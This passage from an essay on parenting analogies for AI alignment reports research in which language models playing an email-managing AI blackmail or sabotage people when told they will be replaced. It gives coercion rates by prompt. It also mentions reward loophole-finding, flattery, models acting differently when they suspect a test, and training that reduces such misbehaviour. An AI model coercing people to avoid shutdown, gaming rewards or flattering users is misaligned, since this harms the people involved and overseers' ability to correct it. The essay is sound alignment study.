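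Byrnes prefers this plan to evolving a caring drive and hoping it works, but he would rather write the drive directly. He expects that by the time researchers can run agents clever enough for the experiment, superhuman AI will have arrived or be very close. He also questions using parenting as a model, because he thinks human infant care combines simple reactions, such as disliking a baby's cry, with a great deal of culture.

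In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" towards people. These proposals concern an AI that cares for others, which is different from an AI that has been cared for. An AI raised kindly might not become kind, and developers might train an AI to look after people without giving it a caregiver. The experiments in which responsive caregivers helped learners explore therefore don't show that those learners would care for anyone.

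Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how AI training has moved towards the carer's role. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward, and the machine often finds loopholes in it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person, infers the reward they seem to be pursuing, and adopts it as its own. If it sees someone reaching for a cup of coffee, it should hand them the cup, not try to get coffee for itself. Training on human feedback replaces the individual with a group of people who compare pairs of outputs.

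Christian argues that adopting a person's goals isn't enough. A system that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble. Carers sometimes have to refuse, and Christian suggests several grounds for doing so: the carer's own wishes, what the person will later be glad of, the person's higher goals, or some objective idea of well-being. He also thinks good care prepares people to manage without it and to care for one another. A chatbot rewarded for a user's mood at the end of each conversation has no incentive to prepare people in this way.

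Parents also use rewards, and children find loopholes in them. Christian describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, then discovered that she was force-feeding him water. Christian sees a parent's rewards as a short-term tactic that serves broader aims, and thinks they can't be the foundation of care. Training an AI with rewards alone therefore copies only a small part of parenting.

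### Do chatbots have disorganised attachment?

Psychologists have linked disorganised attachment to caregivers who both comfort and frighten a child. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, sees a similar contradiction in how companies train chatbots. (A Hofstadter–Möbius loop is Arthur C. Clarke's name for the breakdown of the fictional computer HAL.) Companies reward a model for pleasing users, but they also use harmful requests disguised as innocent ones to train it to be suspicious of users. Hryszko argues that the user becomes a source of both reward and danger, so the model flatters people in normal use and may turn to coercion when someone threatens to shut it down.

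To test this, Hryszko had four models play Alex, an AI that manages a company's email. Alex reads that the chief executive is having an affair and that the company plans to replace Alex. A neutral prompt added facts about the company. In a trusting prompt, colleagues had valued Alex's judgement for 18 months. In a distrustful one, colleagues doubted AI and would soon review Alex's performance. Another language model then judged whether Alex had blackmailed anyone or done something else coercive, such as sabotage. The table shows how often this happened in 200 trials of each kind.

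| Model | Neutral prompt | Trusting prompt | Distrustful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Trusting prompts more than halved coercion by Gemini, a statistically significant difference. Hryszko had also predicted that distrust would increase coercion, but it made no significant difference in Gemini. The other models behaved coercively too rarely for a useful test. Hryszko estimates that confirming Claude's small difference between neutral and trusting prompts would take about 10,800 trials of each.

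The trusting prompt also included a sentence telling Alex that nobody was testing it. In earlier research, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people more often when it seemed to believe the situation was real. That sentence might therefore have increased coercion, or it might have made the models suspect a test.

Hryszko also reports that trust reduced coercion more when Gemini could write private notes before acting. Coercion fell from 42% to 20% with notes, and from 42.4% to 35% without them. But with 100 trials per condition, a standard test of whether the two drops differ gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could explain the difference.

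A simpler explanation for the main result comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It suggests that a model in such a test treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as it predicts an AI character would. A prompt about trusting colleagues may have its effect simply by beginning a different story. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

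The Gemini result is relevant to Yudkowsky's argument because a few friendly sentences changed a machine's behavior. Perhaps the model had learned from human text to respond to friendliness. But the sentences were part of a prompt given to a model that had already been trained, whereas attachment develops through repeated treatment over time.

The analogy could still usefully predict the effects of training. A builder could test this by training copies of one model with different proportions of friendly users and disguised attackers, which Hryszko suggests varying in future work. If Hryszko is right, more contradictory training should increase both flattery and coercion. So far, the analogy's most distinctive behavioural prediction, that distrust would increase coercion, has failed in the only model where it could be tested.

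### Giving reasons or showing examples

Parents often explain why something is wrong as well as showing what to do. Kutasov and colleagues compared explaining with showing by training Claude Sonnet 4 further and testing it in situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
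|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the AI's ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with such discussion | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in all the examples of temptation, so good behaviour alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. To produce the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and leave final decisions to people, and removed them before training. These examples may therefore have differed from the others in tone and content as well as in giving reasons.

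The result from training on advice is more impressive because the advice differed so much from the tests. The AI only had to advise a user who faced a dilemma, while in the tests it had to act itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

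Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. They reasoned that models learn what characters are like largely from human psychology, so a psychologically healthy character might also behave well in new situations. Adding these stories to other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychology mattered or any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

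The order of training may also matter. Anthropic has published a method in which a model reads documents explaining its intended values before it sees examples of acting on them. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models trained this way followed those values significantly better, even in situations the training hadn't covered.

A model can also learn what its values are supposed to be without fully adopting them. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did too. The reasons in the training examples were explanations written for the user, so the results don't show that the model privately reasons the same way.

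The models learned all of these lessons without a caregiver, from finished documents and conversations whose explanations didn't change in response to a particular learner's mistakes. Good recorded explanations are therefore a serious alternative to a live partner for teaching values.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have given copies of one model different kinds of care and then compared their values. A developer could give one copy a warm caregiver that explains its reasons and responds to the copy's mistakes. Another copy could read transcripts of those conversations, which would give it the same explanations but no response to its own mistakes. A third could get the same explanations, along with live corrections, from a cold, hostile teacher.

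The builder would then stop the lessons and introduce strangers. She could measure how often each copy helped when helping meant giving something up, and how often it took advantage of someone who couldn't retaliate. If the copy that only read transcripts did as well as the one with the warm caregiver, the explanations were probably enough. If the copy with the hostile teacher also did as well, warmth made no measurable difference, as Yudkowsky would expect.

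Gopnik's hope that a learner could also form good values of its own would be harder to test. A learner would fail the test if it copied its caregiver's values perfectly, or if it dropped them as soon as it heard a clever argument against them. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which changes of mind counted as improvements, and parents and children often disagree about that.
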